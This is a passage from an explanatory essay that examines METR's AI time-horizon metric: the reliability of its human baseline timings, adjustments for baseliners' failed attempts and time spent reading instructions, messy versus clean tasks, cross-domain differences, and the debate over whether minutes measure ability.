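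METR had human timings for only five of the 31 tasks in TH1.1 rated at eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest. When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. After that, the chart could show that a new model's time horizon exceeded 16 hours, but not by how much.

METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on 20 November 2026 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some abilities were still growing exponentially. Models did worse where the work required judgment. For example, METR staff asked them to design new AI evaluations and considered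 none of the results useful.

Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), citing The Information, reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months for the update and says models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. That doubling time, 110 days, is between TH1.1's rates for models since 2023 and since 2024. Newsroom America and Faisal both say the original chart showed a doubling every four months, but the original 2025 figure was seven months. Four months is close to the TH1.1 rate since 2023.

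If "a work week" means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, growth since GPT-4 has been much faster than the original trend. Starting from 5.4 minutes in March 2023 and doubling every 207 days, the horizon would not have reached 40 hours until March 2028. Reaching a month of work would take about two more doublings, or until mid-2027 at 3.6 months each. However, this comparison uses two different sets of tasks, and Nguyen and Fithian warn that difficulty may not rise with human completion time on longer tasks as it does on the existing ones.

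Cotra doubts that time horizon stays meaningful at such lengths. A one-hour debugging task is hard to divide because each step depends on the last, but a team can usually split a month-long software project into parts. A model that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of almost any size, with other models planning and assigning the work. Cotra thinks this probably won't work completely, because someone still has to understand how the parts fit together.

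Another objection is that the trend does not reliably predict performance on work outside the benchmark. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates on METR's scale with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the METR-style horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure for the same models and 41 times longer than Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. However, Naam estimated the METR-style horizons from a separate index of benchmark scores, and Moss considers the 80% horizons wrong by a factor of about ten. The size of the gap is therefore uncertain, but the company data are a good reason not to assume that a horizon on METR's tasks applies to everyday research work.

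## What a human minute measures

GPT-4's five-minute horizon depends on whom METR timed and how it turned their times into ratings. The people it timed came to each task without the background that someone in an ordinary job would have. METR therefore suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or freelance contractor two hours. It says its times probably overestimate how long an expert would need.

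### Outsiders and insiders

Kwa and colleagues gave contractors a small set of issues (requests to fix or change code) from METR's own software. They compared the contractors' times with those of the maintainers, the METR engineers who look after that code. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. One issue took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 81 minutes.

Because METR rates tasks by outsiders' times, that issue would count as an 81-minute task. With the illustrative slope of 0.6 and the original horizon of 5.4 minutes, GPT-4 would have about a 9% chance of completing it, even though the person who would normally do it needs only five minutes. AI agents that METR ran on the same issues did about as well as expected from the contractors' times, but worse than expected from the maintainers' times. A five-minute horizon therefore refers to tasks that take a capable outsider five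 minutes, and an insider might need much less.

The factor of 5 to 18 probably doesn't apply to the whole task suite. METR designed its tasks to need little background, but an outsider fixing an unfamiliar program first has to learn how it works. Because the experiment covered so few issues, it is better evidence for the direction of the bias than for its size.

In *Against the METR graph* (2026), Nathan Witkin considers the human times too flawed to use. METR recruited people mainly through its employees' professional networks, and Witkin estimates that each HCAST task has only about three successful timings. In the limitations note for METR, Kwa concedes that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would have been faster. But a wider sample of working programmers might have been slower, so the narrow recruitment alone does not show whether the times are too long or too short.

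Witkin also objects that METR paid baseliners $50 to $100 an hour, which rewards slow work. METR did offer the fastest successful person on each task a bonus equal to the full hourly rate multiplied by the average time. Witkin thinks most people had too little chance of winning it. Suppose three equally quick people attempt a task that takes an hour on average, at $75 an hour. Each has a one-in-three chance of a $75 bonus, which is worth $25, or 20 minutes' pay. Working slowly would earn more only for someone who added more than 20 minutes or had no chance of winning. The pay scheme may have lengthened some times, but Witkin has no measurement of how much.

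### Time spent reading instructions

METR staff watched recordings of 50 attempts to see how baseliners spent their time. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, baseliners spent between 25% and 75% of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer, according to a passage from METR's paper that Witkin quotes. They also spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information, such as how to forward a network port.

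GPT-4's original horizon is at the bottom of that 5-to-15-minute range, and the revised one is just below it. A task rated at five minutes might involve 1.25 to 3.75 minutes of work on the problem itself, with the rest being overhead. METR's timing of the SWAA questions left out most of this overhead, so a rated minute means something slightly different on either side of the gap where GPT-4's 50% point lies.

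Whether to subtract the reading time depends on what the estimate is used for. A freelancer also has to read a client's request, and the client pays for that time. But someone who already knows what they want a program to do doesn't need the two minutes of reading.

Counting reading time also makes progress since GPT-4 look slower than it was, because a roughly fixed overhead adds proportionally more to short tasks than to long ones. If reading took two minutes, subtracting it would cut GPT-4's original horizon from 5.4 minutes to 3.4, but Claude Opus 4.5's only from 289 to 287. The doubling time between the two models would fall from 172 days to about 154.

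### Failed attempts and missing timings

METR's ratings of HCAST tasks leave out failed attempts. Suppose two people finish a task in four and nine minutes and a third gives up after 30. METR would rate the task at six minutes, the geometric mean of the two successes. If the third person would have needed at least 30 minutes to finish, the geometric mean of all three times would be at least ten minutes.

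Kwa says METR ignored failures because baseliners often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task, but agrees that counting failures would lengthen the ratings. Longer ratings would mean longer horizons, so on this point METR's method understates what GPT-4 could do. In November 2026, ErnestScribbler estimated that counting failed attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%. The increase for GPT-4 may be smaller if people failed short tasks less often than long ones.

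ErnestScribbler also dropped METR's assumption that each human time is exact, which widened the horizons' confidence intervals by only 14%. Witkin expects the uncertainty about individual ratings to be enormous. That may be right for a task with two or three timings, but independent errors largely average out over a whole suite of tasks.

An error in the same direction on every task does not average out. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error as large as the spread between people would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3. That would put GPT-4's revised estimate anywhere from 1.5 to 8 minutes, a slightly wider range than METR's own interval of 1.6 to 6.9 minutes.

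The next table applies the measured or estimated effects to the revised figure of 3.5 minutes. It assumes that each change would lengthen or shorten all the ratings by the same proportion, so the results are only illustrative.

| Change to the ratings | Effect | GPT-4's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Use times of people who know the project | 5 to 18 times shorter | 12 to 42 seconds |
| Leave out time spent on instructions | 25% to 75% shorter | 0.9 to 2.6 minutes |
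| Use the ordinary average of successful times | about 25% longer | 4.4 minutes |
| Count failed attempts | 28% to 47% longer | 4.5 to 5.1 minutes |

The first two adjustments would lower GPT-4's figure and the last two would raise it. Multiplying them together would count some of the reading time twice, since an outsider's extra time already includes it. The largest adjustment, for familiarity with the project, is the least certain for tasks that need little background.

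*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes another definition, which takes human failures into account. It defines a model's horizon as the longest task length at which the model is more reliable than the baseliners. By this definition, horizons double every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizons over the same period. This avoids holding models to a fixed 50% success rate that people may not reach on long tasks. But the result depends heavily on the baseliners' failures, and if many of those had nothing to do with difficulty, it understates human ability.

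Other tasks have only an estimated time. The original suite had 21 of them, and Nguyen and Fithian put the share in TH1.1 at 29%, or about 66 tasks. As Cotra notes, estimates are more common for long tasks.

Mistakes in the time ratings for the longest tasks hardly affect GPT-4's estimate. On the illustrative curve, GPT-4 has a 2% chance of completing an eight-hour task, or 1% if the task really takes 16 hours. These mistakes matter much more for recent models, and therefore for comparisons between them and GPT-4. Kwa credits a METR colleague, Tom Cunningham, with pointing out that consistently over- or underestimating the length of long tasks could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

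### When the errors don't cancel

ErnestScribbler's doubling times hardly changed, which mostly supports METR's argument that errors shared by all models don't affect the growth rate. Witkin replies that the errors probably vary with task length. An expert can't save much time on a task that takes anyone a few seconds, but might finish a task rated at five hours in one hour. If so, horizons have grown less than METR's chart shows.

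If experts needed only a fifth of the rated time on tasks near Claude Opus 4.5's horizon, but the full rated time on tasks near GPT-4's, the doubling time between the two models would rise by about 67%, from 172 days to 288. Kwa argues that even errors related to task length would not change the doubling time much, because the tasks cover a roughly 10,000-fold range. This is a reasonable defense of the long-run trend, since the same fivefold error would lengthen the doubling time from GPT-2 to Opus 4.5 by about 22%. It is a weaker defense of the growth rate measured from GPT-4.

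ErnestScribbler suspects a bias in the opposite direction, because stronger baseliners may have taken on the harder tasks. The time ratings of those tasks would then be too short relative to those of easier ones, and time horizons would have grown faster than reported. ErnestScribbler could not test this with the public data and has asked METR for the missing data.

### Clean tasks and messy work

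METR's tasks are self-contained and automatically scored, and they tend to have a definite answer. They rarely penalize a single mistake or limit resources, and none involves working with or against other autonomous agents. The task environment usually stays the same unless the model changes it.

Kwa and colleagues scored the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether a task is novel or takes place in a changing environment. Models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length. But their success rates rose at a similar pace on both, and progress on the messier half showed no sign of leveling off.

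Witkin argues that METR's headline result should have been the one for the messier half of its tasks, because those tasks are closer to real software work and no model in the original study succeeded on more than 30% of them. That percentage also depends on how long the messier tasks are, so it does not isolate the effect of messiness, and it describes the models of early 2025. The comparison between messier and less messy tasks of equal length is better evidence, and it suggests that GPT-4's horizon would be shorter on messy work than on METR's tasks as a whole.

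METR found in follow-up work that agents score substantially lower when people judge the whole result than when a program scores it. Newsroom America reports that, in METR's November 2026 update, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Clean tasks may also favor newer models over GPT-4. Kwa points out that developers can train models on any task a computer can score, and do so extensively. Most of that training came after GPT-4. Witkin adds that about 34% of the full HCAST suite has public solutions, which models may have memorized. Of the 35 task families in METR's study that Witkin could identify, 11 had public solutions and another 10 had public tasks without solutions. GPT-4 could only have memorized solutions that were online before its training ended, so later models had at least as much opportunity to memorize them. Neither Kwa nor Witkin measures how much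 such training or memorization raised any model's horizon.

### Minutes of other kinds of work

Tasks that take a human the same amount of time can differ greatly in difficulty for a model. In the 2025 cross-domain study, METR applied a similar method to nine existing benchmarks. The best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes on science questions, competition mathematics and programming. Their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that involve operating a computer through its screen. OSWorld's developers traced 75% of the failures they examined on that computer-use benchmark to inaccurate mouse clicks. Kwa estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the physical world is about two minutes.

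Horizons were growing in every domain, but they doubled about every three months on competition mathematics and only every 20 months for Tesla's self-driving software. Many of the human times in this study were estimates, and METR calls the result for any single benchmark fairly noisy. Witkin, in a comment at the AI publication Transformer, objects that these benchmarks share many of the flaws of METR's own tasks and that AI companies train heavily for them. The study therefore only weakly supports the accuracy of METR's growth rate, but it is good evidence that a horizon on one kind of work does not carry over to another.

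A horizon also makes sense only if longer tasks are harder for models. On METR's own suite, the average slope is 0.6, so each doubling of human time multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. METR considered the relationship too weak to use on any benchmark where most models had a slope below 0.25, a factor of 1.28.

Video length only weakly predicted whether Gemini 1.5 Pro could answer questions about a video. The model answered 82% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67% on videos of 30 minutes to an hour. Extending that decline would give it a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, which is not a useful measure of its ability. This isn't a direct test of human time, though, because a video's length is a poor guide to how long a person needs to answer a question about it. The result on SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs, isn't a direct test either. The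 price of a job did not predict whether o1 could do it, and Kwa says the reason is still unclear.

GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, is a more direct case because METR had human times for it. Those times seemed to predict success well for GPT-4 Turbo but poorly for the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, although the data were noisy. Nguyen and Fithian also list Mertens and colleagues (2026) among those who question whether the concept is valid outside software.

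### Do minutes measure ability?

Even perfectly measured minutes might not be a good scale of ability. Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026) that AI research has no measure on which equal distances represent equal gains in capability. A degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the thermometer, but someone who answers six questions correctly on a mathematics test is not 50% better at mathematics than someone who answers four.

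Lewis suggests that the time people need grows exponentially with a task's difficulty. An adult recalls a multiplication table far faster than a child can work it out, and a mathematics student might need an hour for a question that would take the same adult weeks. Psychological studies of response times show a similar pattern, with a more able person needing some constant fraction of a less able person's time. If Lewis is right, steady gains in a model's ability would produce exponential growth in its time horizon. METR's data fit this description, with the horizon roughly doubling for each additional six percentage points of total score.

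Treating minutes as literal amounts of ability has strange consequences. Lewis gives horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, which were released less than three months apart. By this measure, the 426-minute gain between them is larger than all earlier AI progress, and GPT-4's entire 3.5 minutes is less than 1% of that gain. Lewis allows that time could still be the right measure, since employers pay for labor by the hour, but finds this hard to reconcile with how people judge one another's abilities.

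This objection affects how to describe GPT-4's progress more than the estimate itself. GPT-4 is about halfway from GPT-2 to the leading models of early 2026 on METR's logarithmic scale, but it would be barely above zero on a linear one. Even on the logarithmic scale, doublings may not be equal steps, given the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes.

The trend's shape is disputed, and Lewis also suspects that joining SWAA to HCAST contributed to the apparent acceleration in 2024. Scores began rising faster around when models had mastered the single-step questions and progress depended on HCAST. Small differences in reliability matter more when a task has many steps. A model that gets 95% of single steps right would finish a task of 90 independent steps 1% of the time, while one that gets 98% right would finish it 16% of the time. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had those single-step success rates on SWAA,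 and they completed 1% and 23% of HCAST attempts, respectively. This is only a rough illustration, because real tasks vary in length and allow models to correct mistakes, but it shows how moving to a test with longer tasks can turn a small improvement into a large one.

The essay *The “Length” of “Horizons”* questions whether time horizons describe human ability at all. If they did, it argues, they should help explain what set apart people like Isaac Newton or James Watt, but it is hard to see what those people's time horizons would be. More time is also a poor substitute for more ability on some problems. Lewis asks, for example, how long an average physicist would have needed to discover general relativity in 1915.

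Witkin concludes that researchers should abandon METR's graph and look for better information. Kwa argues that many readers overstate the precision of the horizons, but that estimates spanning several orders of magnitude are enough to show how fast models are improving on software and research tasks. For that purpose, Kwa says, it matters little whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds. Even a fivefold error is small compared with the range of the estimates, so Witkin's evidence does not justify discarding them altogether. But it is reason to treat GPT-4's five minutes as a rating on METR's own scale, which can differ severalfold from the time a particular person would need.
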